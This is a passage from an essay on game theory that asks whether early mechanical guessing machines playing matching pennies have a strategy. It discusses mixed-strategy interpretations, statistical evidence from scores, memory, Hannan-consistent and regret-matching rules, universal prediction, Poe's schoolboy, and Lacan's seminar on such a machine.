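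Poker and tennis players vary their bluffs and serves to avoid being predictable. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen accept these as plausible cases of random choice, but they report Rubinstein's objection to treating them as textbook mixed strategies. In a mixed equilibrium, a player is indifferent between mixing and sticking to one of the options in the mixture, but a poker player has reason to prefer occasional bluffing to bluffing every time, because opponents soon notice constant bluffing.

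The objection is right about the textbook equilibrium, but it also shows why someone might prefer the coin to the lever. The lever does as well as the coin only against an opponent who keeps choosing with equal odds, and does much worse against one who watches and adapts. Von Neumann and Morgenstern justified randomising as a form of concealment, and *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* builds that motive into the theory. In its model, each player assigns some probability to the opponent finding out his mixed strategy. In matching pennies, call this probability r and suppose that an opponent who finds out nothing plays with equal odds. A player committed to heads then wins with probability (1 − r)/2, since an opponent who has found out is certain to play tails. A player who tosses a fair coin wins with probability one half even if the opponent has found out the odds, so the coin is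 strictly better whenever r is above zero. The paper proves, for two-person games in general and with technical exceptions, that equilibria of such a model can come arbitrarily close to the usual mixed ones while almost every player strictly prefers the strategy he uses.

On a different reading, the odds describe what the opponent believes. Each player makes a definite choice instead of randomising, and the other player, who doesn't know that choice, gives heads and tails equal probability. On this reading, the coin and the tape are alike as long as the tape stays secret. But once one visitor has a copy, the tape machine would have a pure strategy against that visitor and a mixed one against everyone else, although nothing in the machine had changed. Osborne and Rubinstein add that the reading predicts very little. In matching pennies, any move is a best response if both players believe the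 odds are equal.

John Harsanyi showed in 1973 how a player with a definite reason for every move could still look random. Suppose each player in matching pennies has a slight preference for heads or tails, which varies from round to round and which only that player knows. If the opponent is equally likely to show either side, heads and tails are equally likely to win, so even a tiny preference decides the move. If the two preferences are equally common, each player shows heads half the time without tossing a coin, and the other faces even odds. The preferences can be as small as we like, so the game can be arbitrarily close to ordinary matching pennies. Harsanyi proved that mixed equilibria in almost all games arise in this way.

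In a long game against one opponent, the argument works only if the player's tastes keep changing. A player with a lasting taste for heads would play heads in every round, like the stuck lever, and the opponent would soon learn this. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen regard Harsanyi's account as a sensible way to analyse games from outside, but not as advice to a player. None of the six machines has tastes, so the account could apply to them only loosely.

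A looser version lets the move depend on any private detail unrelated to the payoffs, such as the player's mood. Osborne and Rubinstein raise three objections to this in their notes. People usually give reasons for their choices, so it is hard to believe that irrelevant details decide them. The behaviour is also fragile, because if a manager's decisions depend on his breakfast, a change of diet can upset everyone's expectations. Finally, anyone who uses this reading ought to say which details the players rely on, though few do.

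These objections are much weaker against a relay machine than against a person. In Shannon's machine, the position of a rotating part decides the move whenever the records show no pattern, and that position has no bearing on who wins. Nobody needs to guess at this hidden detail, because it is in the design, and nobody expects the machine to give a reason for an individual random move. Only the objection about fragility still applies, because the moves would become predictable if the part turned slowly enough for a visitor to time it.

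Biologists often prefer a fourth reading, in which the odds describe a population. A room might have 50 levers stuck on heads and 50 stuck on tails. A visitor who plays one round against a lever picked at random faces the same odds as against a coin, though each lever always makes the same move. In a second round against the same lever, the visitor would know what to play. So this reading explains how a population can have a mixed strategy, but not how a single machine can have one.

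Rubinstein (1991) argued in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* that game theorists don't use "strategy" in its usual sense of a plan of action, and that this mismatch often causes confusion. He preferred to say that an equilibrium strategy describes the player's plan together with the considerations that make it a good one. If so, a coin that someone tosses to stay unpredictable differs from a loose lever that happens to fall with the same odds, because only the coin's odds were chosen for a reason. But that reason belongs to whoever chose the coin, and inspecting the coin would not reveal it.

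### How much a score can prove

A coin and a lever can both have a strategy in the formal sense, so someone who thinks SEER had more of a strategy than either may point to its reported 5,218 wins in 9,795 rounds against people. The discussion below assumes that Tian and colleagues copied that figure correctly.

A machine that tossed a fair coin in every round would win half of n rounds on average, with a standard deviation of √n/2. For 9,795 rounds, the average is 4,897.5 wins and the standard deviation is about 49.5. SEER won 320.5 more rounds than that average, a difference of about 6.5 standard deviations. A coin-tossing machine would do that well less than once in ten billion contests of the same length. A fair coin wins each round with probability one half whatever the opponent does, so the calculation holds even if the visitors differed in skill or didn't play independently.

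Hagelbarger also could not have produced such a surplus by stopping the count at a lucky moment. The chance that a machine that plays by coin flips is ever that far ahead in its first 9,795 rounds is only about twice the chance that it is that far ahead at the end.

The same percentage in a short game would mean nothing. In 100 rounds the standard deviation is 5, so 53 wins is only 0.6 standard deviations above the average, and a coin wins at least 53 rounds in 100 about 31 per cent of the time. If a machine wins a share w of its rounds, its expected lead over chance, in standard deviations, is

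(2w − 1)√n.

Researchers often take a gap of two standard deviations as a minimum for ruling out luck. With w at 53.3 per cent, the expected gap reaches that size when n is (2/0.066)², or about 920 rounds. Even in a contest that long, the actual gap would be too small about half the time, because the score is as likely to fall below its expected value as above it. Being about 98 per cent sure of a large enough gap would take four times as many rounds, roughly 3,700. A colleague who lost a few dozen rounds to one of the Bell Laboratories machines had hardly any evidence that it was better than a coin.

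In the simulated contest between the two machines, the evidence builds up only over many rounds. Shannon's machine won 1,128 of the 2,000 rounds that Breazu and colleagues ran, a lead of 5.7 standard deviations. But only three of the ten 200-round games, taken separately, ended with a lead of more than two standard deviations. Over the first 50 rounds of all ten games, Shannon's machine won 269 of 500, a lead of 1.7 standard deviations. The strength of the old report of "about 55-45" also depends on the number of rounds. It would be strong evidence as a percentage of several thousand rounds, but very weak evidence as the score of a single 100-round game.

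### Reliable losers and lucky winners

Suppose a crossed wire had made SEER display heads whenever its circuits chose tails, and tails whenever they chose heads, while its memory still used the circuits' choices. If its visitors had made the same choices, it would have lost 5,218 of the 9,795 rounds. That score would be 6.5 standard deviations below the average for a fair coin, and would be as strong evidence as its real score that SEER was not tossing one. A machine needs as strong a connection with its opponent's choices to lose reliably as to win reliably. Swapping heads and tails would not change a fair coin's chances of winning, but anyone who noticed SEER's losses could turn it into a winner by uncrossing the wire.

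An even score also doesn't show that a machine plays at random. The stuck lever wins exactly half the rounds against someone who strictly alternates, and every machine on the shelf wins half on average against a coin. A score depends on both players, so the same machine can have a high, low or even score against different opponents.

Some machines win with no plan. If a thousand coin machines each played 100 rounds, about 28 would win 60 or more, and a visitor who saw only those 28 might well think them clever. Having the winners play again would correct this impression, because they would win about half of their next rounds, like the others.

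Playing again doesn't help if the winner scored well because of its opponent's bias, since the bias is still there. A lever stuck on heads would have matched SEER's record if the visitors had chosen heads in 53.3 per cent of the rounds. The lever can even outscore Shannon's more elaborate machine. Against a visitor who plays heads with probability 0.6 in every round and has no other habit, the lever wins 60 per cent of the rounds. Shannon's machine does little better than even, because it records whether people repeat their previous choice, and this visitor does so only 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52).

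A fuller record of the game can distinguish such a bias from good timing. If the machine's move in each round were unrelated to its opponent's, the formula for a single round, pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), would also give the machine's approximate share of wins, where p and q are now the shares of rounds in which the machine and its opponent play heads. When both play heads 60 per cent of the time, this comes to 52 per cent. A share reliably above that means the machine tends to play heads in the same rounds as its opponent. For the stuck lever, p is 1 and the formula gives exactly q, so the opponent's bias accounts for its whole score.

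Even good timing doesn't prove that the machine responds to its opponent, because the opponent may be responding to the machine. Suppose the machine plays from a short repeating tape that happens to hold three heads followed by three tails, and its opponent always copies the machine's previous choice. Their choices match except when the tape switches sides, every third round, so the machine wins two rounds in three. Both players choose heads half the time, so bias alone would give the machine only an even score. The whole surplus comes from the opponent's habit, since the machine would have played the same moves against anybody.

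To find out which player is responding to its opponent, one has to change the opponent's choices and watch what the machine does next. The lever and the tape would keep making the same moves and the coin would keep the same odds, but the copier would play differently in the next round.

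## What memory of past rounds adds

The copier responds to a change in its opponent's play because its internal state is different after tails than after heads. Part of a machine's internal state is memory if it depends on past rounds and affects later moves. The choices written on the tape affect every move, but they aren't memory because somebody wrote them before the game. A scratch that a visitor leaves on the casing depends on past rounds, but it isn't memory because it affects no move.

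The six machines carry very different information from one round to the next. The last column gives the number of bits each machine needs to store it in a game of 100 rounds.

| Machine | What it carries over | Binary digits |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck lever | nothing | 0 |
| Coin | nothing | 0 |
| Tape | the number of rounds played | 7 |
| Copier | the opponent's last choice | 1 |
| Predictor | the opponent's last choice, the present situation and the records for all eight situations | 20 |
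| Table | the full history | up to 198 |

The tape has more memory than the copier, because it needs seven binary digits to tell its hundred positions apart and the copier has only one. But after 50 rounds the tape is in the same position whoever it has played, while the copier's digit depends on its opponent. The copier therefore ranks above the tape if we rank the machines by how much they remember about their opponents. The table ranks first by either measure, though it needs almost ten times the predictor's memory to make the same moves.

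### Remembering the opponent or remembering who won

A machine could also remember only how well it has done. Suppose that no wire runs to it from the opponent's button, and that after each round a bell tells it whether it has won. It keeps its choice after a win and switches after a loss. This looks like a different way of playing from the copier's, since the machine never receives the opponent's choice at all. Yet for a matcher the two rules give the same moves, provided that both machines start with the same choice:

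- If the matcher won the last round, the two choices agreed. By staying with its own choice, it plays what the opponent just played.
- If the matcher lost, the choices differed. There are only two options, so by switching it again plays what the opponent just played.

One of these cases holds after every round, so from the second round on both machines always play the opponent's previous choice.

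The proof depends on the rules of the game. For the other player, who wins when the choices differ, "stay after a win, switch after a loss" means playing the opposite of what the opponent last played. If there were three options, a machine that knew only that it had lost couldn't copy its opponent, because the opponent could have made either of two choices. In matching pennies, a player's own choice and the result together always reveal the opponent's choice. A record of play therefore can't show whether a matcher is copying its opponent's last choice or staying after a win and switching after a loss. A later section describes an experiment that can.

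### What one remembered choice is worth

After the first round, the copier wins whenever its opponent repeats a choice. The stuck lever wins whenever its opponent plays heads. So the copier does better than the lever against anyone who repeats more often than they play heads, and worse against anyone who does the reverse. These are the long-run results against four opponents:

| Opponent | Copier wins | Stuck lever wins |
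|---|---|---|
| Plays heads with probability 0.6, independently each round | 52% | 60% |
| Repeats their last choice with probability 0.7 | 70% | 50% |
| Repeats their last choice with probability 0.3 | 30% | 50% |
| Strictly alternates | none after the first round | 50% |

If an opponent plays heads with probability p in every round, the copier wins whenever two successive choices agree, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)², or 0.52 when p is 0.6. Whenever p is between one half and one, the copier's win rate is lower than the lever's by (1 − p)(2p − 1). The gap is largest when p is three quarters, where the lever wins 75 per cent of the rounds and the copier 62.5. The copier does worse because it plays heads only as often as its opponent does, and it would win more often by playing the more common choice every time.

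Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2015) use the copier's rule as an example of what a player can guarantee. Whatever the opponent does, the copier's long-run share of heads approaches the opponent's. This guarantee is useless by itself, since it holds even against an opponent who strictly alternates between heads and tails.

Against an opponent who repeats with probability r, the copier wins a share r of the rounds, so it does well or badly depending on which way the opponent leans. Shannon's machine can adapt to either. Once its records are full, the current one shows two repeats with probability r², and the machine's prediction is then right with probability r. It predicts a change with probability (1 − r)², and is then right with probability 1 − r. Otherwise it guesses. Its share of wins is

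r³ + (1 − r)³ + r(1 − r) = r² + (1 − r)².

This is 58 per cent both for r = 0.7 and for r = 0.3. With the extra memory, the machine does 12 percentage points worse than the copier against an opponent who tends to repeat, and 28 points better against one who tends to change. The extra memory is therefore worth having when the kind of opponent isn't known in advance.

### Is memory necessary, and is it enough?

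One might argue that a strategy is more than a habit because a player with a strategy takes account of what has happened so far. A device can do this only if it keeps some trace of past rounds. The lever and the coin keep none, so by this argument neither has a strategy.

The coin is also a counterexample to the argument. Someone who tosses a coin in every round because nobody can exploit it surely has a strategy, yet she doesn't need to remember anything about the game, not even how many rounds she has played. A defender of the argument may reply that the strategy is hers and the coin is only her instrument. That may be so, but then she differs from the coin in having a reason to play this way, not in remembering past rounds. The argument also fails for a game of a single round, where there are no past rounds to remember but a player can still decide to toss a coin on the basis of the same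 calculation.

A record of past rounds does not by itself give a machine a strategy. If the coin machine had a printer that recorded every choice and result on a roll of paper, a visitor could reconstruct the whole game from the roll. But the machine would still choose by tossing a coin, without consulting the record.

The printed roll isn't memory by the definition above, because it affects no move, so it leaves open whether memory is sufficient for a strategy. A faulty lever suggests that memory is sufficient only in the formal sense. The lever's pivot swells when warm, and each time the visitor presses the button for tails, current flows past the pivot and heats it. After several tails the lever jams on tails, and it drops back to heads when it cools. This lever has memory of its opponent's choices that affects its moves, and it may even win more than half its rounds against people who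 play long runs of the same choice. But an engineer would call it broken, just like a lever that has rusted solid, which also has a strategy in the formal sense.

A machine does need memory if its strategy is to respond to the particular opponent it faces. If the opponent's past moves don't affect the machine's internal state, they don't affect its odds of playing heads, so it plays the same way against every opponent. Suppose half of all visitors always play heads and the other half always play tails. Any move that beats one group loses to the other, so the lever, the coin and the tape each win half their rounds, averaged over the two groups. The copier wins every round after the first against both groups.

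The claim assumes that the opponent's past choices are the only information available. But Poe's schoolboy also read his opponents' body language, as Breazu and colleagues note. Reading body language lets a player respond to an opponent in the first round, which the relay machines couldn't do.

### Playing against the past

The copier needs only one bit of memory to respond to its opponent, but it responds badly to many opponents. In the 1950s, the mathematicians James Hannan and David Blackwell showed how well a player with more memory is guaranteed to do against any opponent.

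Hannan was an army weather forecaster during the Second World War. In *A Conversation with James Hannan* (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, 2010), he says that at one point his unit made forecasts by searching old records for days like the present one and predicting what had usually followed. Shannon's machine predicts its opponents' choices in much the same way. In work published in 1957, Hannan asked how a player should use the record of an opponent's past choices in a repeated game.

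The obvious strategy for a matcher, playing whatever the opponent has played more often so far, can do much worse than always making the same choice. *Universal Prediction of Individual Sequences* (Feder, Merhav and Gutman, 1992) gives an example in which the opponent alternates between heads and tails, starting with heads, and the machine guesses at random whenever the two counts are equal. They are equal before every odd round, so the machine wins half of those. Before every even round heads is one ahead, so the machine plays heads and loses, because the opponent plays tails. The machine wins only a quarter of its rounds, while either fixed choice would have won half.

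A Hannan strategy avoids this by smoothing the rule, so that a small lead in the count has only a small effect on the odds. In Feder and colleagues' version, if the opponent has played heads d more times than tails in t rounds, the machine plays heads with probability

1/2 + d / (2√(t + 2)),

or with certainty if this comes to more than one, and never if it comes to less than zero. After 98 rounds the square root is 10. A lead of four for heads then gives heads a probability of 70 per cent, and a lead of ten makes it certain. Against strict alternation the lead is never more than one, so the odds approach equality and the machine's share of wins approaches one half.

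We can measure how well such a rule does by comparing the machine's score with that of the better fixed choice, "always heads" or "always tails", picked with hindsight. In *A General Class of Adaptive Strategies*, Hart and Mas-Colell (1999) define a player's regret for an action as the change in their average payoff if they had always taken that action instead. A strategy is Hannan-consistent if, in the long run, no regret stays above zero, whatever the opponent does. In effect, a matcher with such a strategy eventually wins at least as large a share of rounds as the better fixed choice would have won.

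Feder and colleagues proved that over n rounds, a machine using the rule above loses on average at most √(n + 1) + 1/2 more rounds than the better fixed choice does. In 100 rounds that is up to 10.5 extra losses, so against an opponent who plays heads 60 per cent of the time, the machine is guaranteed to win only 49.5 per cent of rounds on average. In 10,000 rounds the maximum is about 100 extra losses, or one per cent, and the guaranteed average rises to 59 per cent.

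No machine that only counts rounds can be Hannan-consistent, because it would have to win nearly every round against both "always heads" and "always tails" while playing the same way in both games. Shannon's machine isn't Hannan-consistent either, although it remembers past rounds. An opponent who tracks the machine's records with pencil and paper can hold it to one win in four, while either always playing heads or always playing tails would win at least half the rounds. A machine needs randomness as well as memory, because otherwise an opponent who knows its rule can predict every move and win every round.

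### Steering by regret

Blackwell reached the same kind of guarantee in a different way. His paper *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* appeared in March 1956, the same month as Hagelbarger's description of SEER, and concerns games in which each round has several payoffs at once. He asked when a player can force the average of these payoffs into a chosen region. As Hart and Mas-Colell state the theorem, the player can do this for a closed convex region if, for every flat boundary with the region on one side, the player can choose moves with odds that keep the expected payoff on that side, whatever the opponent does. Blackwell later saw that this could yield Hannan's result. To get it, the player treats the regrets as the payoffs and aims for the region where none of them is positive.

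Under a rule that Hart and Mas-Colell call regret-matching, the machine uses the results of past rounds to set the probabilities for its next move. Suppose that in 100 rounds the opponent has played heads 58 times and the machine has won 40 rounds. "Always heads" would have won 18 more rounds, and "always tails" two more. The machine plays each option with a probability in proportion to these extra wins, so it plays heads with a probability of 90 per cent.

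If the opponent now plays heads, the deficit for heads grows by one if the machine plays tails (a 10 per cent chance), and the deficit for tails shrinks by one if it plays heads (a 90 per cent chance). The expected changes are +0.1 and −0.9, which cancel when weighted by the present deficits, because 18 × 0.1 = 2 × 0.9. If the opponent plays tails, the signs reverse and the changes cancel again. On a chart with the two deficits as coordinates, the expected step is therefore at right angles to the line from the origin to the current point, and every step has length one. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the origin grows by at most one per round on average. Negative deficits count as zero here, and if neither deficit is positive, the machine can play either side. After n rounds the typical deficit is at most about √n, so the regret per round is at most about 1/√n, which shrinks towards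 zero.

Hannan's method needs only a count of the opponent's choices, while regret-matching also needs the machine's own score. SEER similarly keeps a record of its successes as well as a counter. With either method the memory has to grow, though slowly, because a count of a million rounds takes more digits than a count of a hundred.

### Predicting any sequence

A Hannan-consistent machine may win only half its rounds against an opponent who strictly alternates, because neither fixed choice does better than that. But a machine that remembers its opponent's last choice and plays the opposite wins every round after the first. A stricter standard would compare the machine with every player with some limited memory.

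How much memory a machine needs depends on its opponent. An opponent who repeats the cycle heads, heads, tails, tails is equally likely to play heads or tails after either choice, so the last choice alone doesn't help predict the next one, and the copier wins half its rounds. But the last two choices determine the next. Two heads are always followed by tails, heads and then tails by another tails, and so on round the cycle. In general, an opponent with a long enough cycle can look random to a machine with a short memory and be entirely predictable to one with a longer memory.

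Feder and colleagues proved that one predictor can nonetheless cope with all such opponents. On any infinite sequence of heads and tails, its share of errors approaches the smallest share that a machine with finitely many states could achieve, even if someone who knew the whole sequence chose the machine. The predictor needs no advance information about the sequence.

The predictor keeps a separate count for each possible run of the opponent's last k choices, and applies the smoothed rule within each. With k = 1 there are two counts, one for what follows heads and one for what follows tails, which are enough to predict strict alternation. With k = 2 there are four, which are enough to predict the cycle of heads, heads, tails, tails. The predictor increases k as the game goes on. If k stopped growing, some opponent would have a pattern too long for it to detect. If k grew too fast, most of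 the 2ᵏ counts would be too nearly empty to be useful, so k can grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi describe the 1992 predictor as a Hannan strategy that nobody had recognised as one.

The pattern-matching program that Breazu and colleagues used to beat both Bell Laboratories machines ran into the same limit. In ten games of 200 rounds against Shannon's machine, it based 671 of its 2,000 choices on a match of three rounds, but only 12 on a match of five and none on a longer match. A round can go four ways for the opponent (same or different, won or lost), so there are 256 possible sequences of four rounds, too many for all of them to occur in a game of 200 rounds.

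These results concern the very long run, and the guarantees are weak for any game of a length that a person would play. Feder and colleagues showed that a machine with S states can beat the best predictor that uses only the last k choices by at most √(ln S / (2(k + 1))). Even for a machine with two states, k must be at least 34 to bring this limit below ten percentage points, and a predictor with that much memory needs more than 17 billion separate counts. This is a worst-case bound, and a much shorter memory would be enough against most opponents. Still, a relay machine has a fixed number of relays, so it can't keep lengthening its memory. Meron and Feder (2004) studied that case in *Finite-memory universal prediction of individual sequences* and derived bounds on how small the long-run regret of a predictor with K states can be.

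### Does a machine that learns change its strategy?

In the game between two copies of Shannon's machine, one copy at first predicted that its opponent would repeat its choice after winning with it twice. By round 21, it predicted that the opponent would switch in that situation. An observer might well say it had changed its strategy.

Hart and Mas-Colell's terms rule out this description. They call the choice in a single round an "action" and reserve "strategy" for the rule that covers every history, so a whole learning procedure is a single strategy that the player has from the first round to the last. The wiring of Shannon's machine did not change between rounds 5 and 21. The same rule gave a different answer because it received a different history. Hagelbarger used "strategy" in this sense when he credited both machines with versions of the same strategy, since they share a method of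 learning. Shannon instead used it for something that a learning machine improves.

The case for a single fixed rule is hard to fault as mathematics, but it also covers players who change how they play. If a player's odds depend only on the history, somebody can always write one rule that covers every change of mind in advance. A woman might play heads for 50 rounds, see that she is losing, and begin to copy her opponent. If she would have done the same after any similar run of losses, she too has followed one strategy throughout. Yet she has plainly abandoned one way of playing for another, and we need a word for the way of playing she abandoned.

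One exact candidate for the strategy of Shannon's machine is its current way of responding to the eight situations. At any moment, the record for each situation makes the machine predict a repeat, predict a change or guess, so there are 3⁸, or 6,561, possible ways of responding. The learning rule moves the machine from one to another. Before round 5 it predicted a repeat in one situation and guessed in the other seven, and after round 12 it would have guessed in all eight. On this view, the machine often changes its strategy. The strategy could instead be the learning rule itself, which stays the same unless someone rewires the machine.

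It would be odd to apply the first description to the copier and say that it adopts a new strategy whenever its opponent switches sides, because it always gives the same response to the same last choice. Shannon's machine can respond differently to the same situation because of what happened in between, so it is reasonable to say that it learns and the copier only reacts. This distinction depends on where the situation ends and the record begins. In Shannon's machine, separate relays hold the two, so the observer doesn't choose the boundary. The table makes the same moves but has no such division. It looks up each answer under the full history, which never repeats within a game, so nothing in the table corresponds to a revised expectation.

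## Whether a strategy needs a view of the opponent's mind

Shannon's machine learns from its opponent's choices, and it would learn the same things from a clockwork toy that made the same choices. One might object that a strategist puts herself in her opponent's place, asks what he expects of her, and chooses accordingly. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can rely on weather records because the weather doesn't respond to her plans, but an opponent in matching pennies chooses partly by guessing what the other player will do. On this view, a player who treats her opponent like the weather hasn't understood that she is in a game, and none of the six machines has a strategy.

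### Poe's schoolboy

In Edgar Allan Poe's "The Purloined Letter", the detective Dupin describes a player of this kind, a boy of about eight who won all the marbles in his school at "even and odd". In this game, one player hides some marbles in his hand and the other guesses whether the number is even or odd, winning a marble if he is right and losing one if he is wrong. The guesser therefore has the same role as the matcher in matching pennies.

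Suppose a simpleton holds an even number, and the boy guesses odd and loses. The boy judges that this opponent is just cunning enough to change to odd next time, so he guesses odd again and wins. If the opponent is slightly cleverer, the boy expects him to think first of changing too, but then to decide that a change is too obvious and hold an even number again. So the boy guesses even and wins.

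Poe stops there, but the same step can be repeated:

| Opponent, after holding even | Reasoning | Holds next | Boy should guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpleton | "I'll change." | odd | odd |
| One degree cleverer | "He expects a change, so I'll stay." | even | even |
| Two degrees cleverer | "He expects me to stay, so I'll change." | odd | odd |
| Three degrees cleverer | "He expects a change, so I'll stay." | even | even |

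The answers alternate with each degree of cleverness, so the boy loses if he misjudges his opponent by one degree but wins if he misjudges by two. He also can't work out the degree from the move, since a simpleton and someone two degrees cleverer both change. Whatever the boy thinks about his opponent's mind, his guess depends only on whether he expects the opponent to repeat or change, and Shannon's machine records whether its opponent repeats or changes.

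When Dupin asks the boy how he judges people, the boy says he copies the other player's facial expression as closely as he can and waits to see what thoughts or feelings come to him. If six opponents in ten are simpletons and the rest are one degree cleverer, a guesser who ignores faces and always expects a change wins 60 per cent of second rounds. Reading faces does better only if it sorts people correctly more than 60 per cent of the time.

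### When both players reason this way

The boy wins because he predicts his opponents' choices and they don't predict his. If he expects odd, he guesses odd. An opponent who foresees this holds even, a boy who foresees that guesses even, and an opponent who foresees that holds odd again. If both players reason this way, no pair of definite choices is stable, because one of them would always want to change.

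Reasoning about other people's reasoning doesn't always go round in circles. In 1945 the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan published a puzzle in which it comes to an end. A prison director has three white discs and two black ones, and fastens a white disc to the back of each of three prisoners. They can see each other's discs but not their own, and the first to deduce his own colour goes free. Each of them can reason as follows:

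1. Suppose my disc is black. Then each of the others sees one black disc and one white one.
2. Each of them would think that if his own disc were black too, the third man would see two black discs and leave at once.
3. When nobody left, each of them would conclude that his own disc was white, and go.
4. They haven't gone, so my disc is white.

All three prisoners reach the door together. Courtois and Tazdaït (2021), in *Jacques Lacan and Game Theory*, regard the prisoners' reasoning as perhaps the first argument about a game to rest on common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The prisoners can reach an answer because a disc keeps its colour whatever anyone infers about it, whereas in even and odd the guesser tries to infer a choice that his opponent makes with that inference in mind.

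Poe also gives the guesser an advantage that isn't in the rules. Science News' *The tell-tale anecdote* points out that the game is symmetric, so the player who hides the marbles can predict the guess and do the opposite. Ariel Rubinstein and Kfir Eliaz tested Poe's story on students and, according to Courtois and Tazdaït, found that the guesser was more likely to win. The payoffs can't explain this, and Eliaz and Rubinstein classed it as a framing effect, which comes from the way a game is described. The result gives Poe some support, but being more likely to win is far from winning every marble in the school, as the boy in his story does.

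Courtois and Tazdaït offer a further defence of Poe, based on level-k reasoning, a theory that economists developed in the 1990s. In this theory, each player thinks a limited number of steps ahead, and the best reply to someone who thinks k steps ahead is to think k + 1. This makes the boy's method sound, but only if his opponents stop after one or two steps and he can tell where each of them stops, which is all his gift consists of.

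### Guilbaud on the ruse

The mathematician Georges Guilbaud, who introduced game theory to French readers, had objected to the first condition in a 1949 review of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book. Liu (2010), in *The Cybernetic Unconscious*, quotes his complaint that Poe makes one player much more intelligent than the other, "and the analysis is therefore easy". Guilbaud asked what happens when two people have played each other so long that they reason equally well. He answered that each must choose at random, while taking advantage of any mistake the other makes.

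He reached this answer by analysing the ruse. A player who uses a ruse tries to guess the opponent's intentions and hide his own. If he always uses the same trick, the opponent learns it and it stops working, so he has to vary it. Suppose the player with the marbles stays when a simpleton would change, in a randomly chosen share t of rounds. An opponent who knows t can win a share of rounds equal to the larger of t and 1 − t. If t is 0.8, for example, the opponent expects the trick every time and wins 80 per cent of rounds. Knowing t gives the opponent no advantage only when t is one half, which means the player uses the trick or not with equal chance.

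Guilbaud compared Poe's game with an episode that von Neumann and Morgenstern had taken from the Sherlock Holmes stories. Holmes is on a train to Dover, hoping to escape to the Continent, and his enemy Moriarty is pursuing him. Each can get off at Dover or at Canterbury, the only stop on the way, and Moriarty kills Holmes if they choose the same station. Von Neumann and Morgenstern concluded that Moriarty should go to Dover 60 per cent of the time and that Holmes should get off at Canterbury 60 per cent of the time. Holmes then dies 48 per cent of the time. These odds follow if, for example, Moriarty values catching Holmes at 100, losing him to the Continent at −50, and leaving him at Canterbury at 0. If Moriarty keeps to his odds, he averages 40 wherever Holmes gets off, so Holmes cannot lower that average by understanding Moriarty's character.

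Courtois and Tazdaït object that Guilbaud's players needn't wait until they are equals to choose at random, since choosing with equal odds protects a player from the first round. That is good advice for the players the boy beats, but the boy himself would win fewer marbles if he tossed a coin while he could still read his opponents.

Guilbaud called random choice a defensive position, and also a base for an attack when the opponent makes mistakes. A player can't do both in the same round but can switch from one to the other, as Shannon's machine does when it stops choosing at random and starts predicting from a pattern.

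### Lacan asks what it means for a machine to play

Guilbaud became a close friend of Lacan's and, according to *The game is afoot* (Nessah, Tazdaït and Vahabi, 2021), taught him the principles of game theory at his request. On 23 March 1955, Lacan devoted a session of his seminar to a machine that played even and odd. He named neither the machine nor its builders, and he admitted that he hadn't seen it, though he had heard that it managed to win. He told his audience that such machines raised the questions of what a strategy is and how a machine can take part in one.

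Lacan began with Poe's schoolboy, whose story he had noticed "the cyberneticists" using. Liu argues that he was referring to Guilbaud and another mathematician, Jacques Riguet. Lacan retold the boy's reasoning and added a third step, at which a very intelligent player sees that the best trick is to play like an idiot, which leads back to the first step. He allowed that such a boy might have existed and won more than his share, and that we have to start by supposing that the other player thinks as we do. But he held that this assumption can't explain the boy's success, because the reasoning only goes back and forth.

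A person playing against a machine doesn't start swinging between guesses about what the opponent is thinking. The person has no reason to wonder whether the machine is stupid or clever, or whether it will act on its first thought or its second, and its appearance gives no clues. The machine can't put itself in the person's place. The person can only study how the machine combines the results it has received.

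Lacan made up six rounds to show what he meant, writing plus and minus for the two choices. The machine wins if they agree.

| Round | Person | Machine | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | plus | minus | person |
| 2 | plus | minus | person |
| 3 | plus | minus | person |
| 4 | plus | plus | machine |
| 5 | minus | plus | person |
| 6 | minus | minus | machine |

The machine starts by repeating the same answer. After three losses, a part that counts them makes it change its answer, and it wins because the person is slow to react. In round 5, the person expects the machine to stay with plus, so the person switches and wins. The person then expects plus again, but a second part makes the machine change back, and the machine wins.

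Lacan argued that a machine with enough such parts, grouping eight or ten past results instead of three, would produce a contest much like one between two people, and would soon be too complicated for him to follow. He didn't claim that the three-result machine would beat anyone. Against the same six choices, the copier would have won four rounds if it had started with minus.

Lacan added that he could always rebuild the machine's workings on paper, so it had no reason to win except that he would get tired. He conceded too much for a machine without a random device, because a person with an accurate copy on paper would win every round. He may have conceded too little for a machine with one, since that person would win only three rounds in four against Shannon's machine and half against a coin. Lacan asked in passing whether his machine would play at random and dismissed the question as meaningless.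 In his view, what mattered was the order of its answers.

He never defined a strategy, but he came closest when he suggested that a machine is strategic because it works on symbols. The machine takes in pluses and minuses that stand for choices or results, groups them by rule, and produces another plus or minus. By that standard, the copier and the predictor qualify without any idea of their opponent, while the coin and the lever fail. But if a person decides to toss a coin in every round, her strategy would then have to come from something other than the way she produces her moves.

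Lacan also distinguished two things that people call memory: living tissue may react differently to an experience the second time, while a machine keeps a series of marks. He compared this series to the recollection of a life story in psychoanalysis, and said that an error entering it alters everything that came before. This is not literally true of Shannon's machine, where a new entry leaves the previous one unchanged. The new entry can only change the previous one's effect, since one "same" leads to a prediction only if another follows it.

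Lacan followed Sigmund Freud, who had found that numbers people named at random were connected with events in their lives. Lacan argued that, if so, nobody chooses at random by trying to, and a machine might in time discover the pattern in a person's choices. A week later, he told the seminar that playing the game reasonably requires trying to give the opponent nothing to hold on to. This is the defensive half of Guilbaud's solution, but Lacan doubted that people could carry it out. The Bell Laboratories machines could win because people do find it difficult, whether or not Freud's explanation was right. Lacan's doubt doesn't apply to coin tosses, because their results don't depend on anyone's past.

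At that second meeting, Lacan had two members of the seminar play each other. One of them, Octave Mannoni, said he had cheated by taking some of his choices from the order of Mallarmé's verses and others from telephone and car numbers. His moves, like the tape's, did not depend on his opponent's, and they were safe as long as the opponent didn't guess which book he was using. Mannoni also objected that Lacan hadn't really got rid of the relation between two minds. Lacan replied that he wasn't trying to, and had only picked a case in which one could leave it out.

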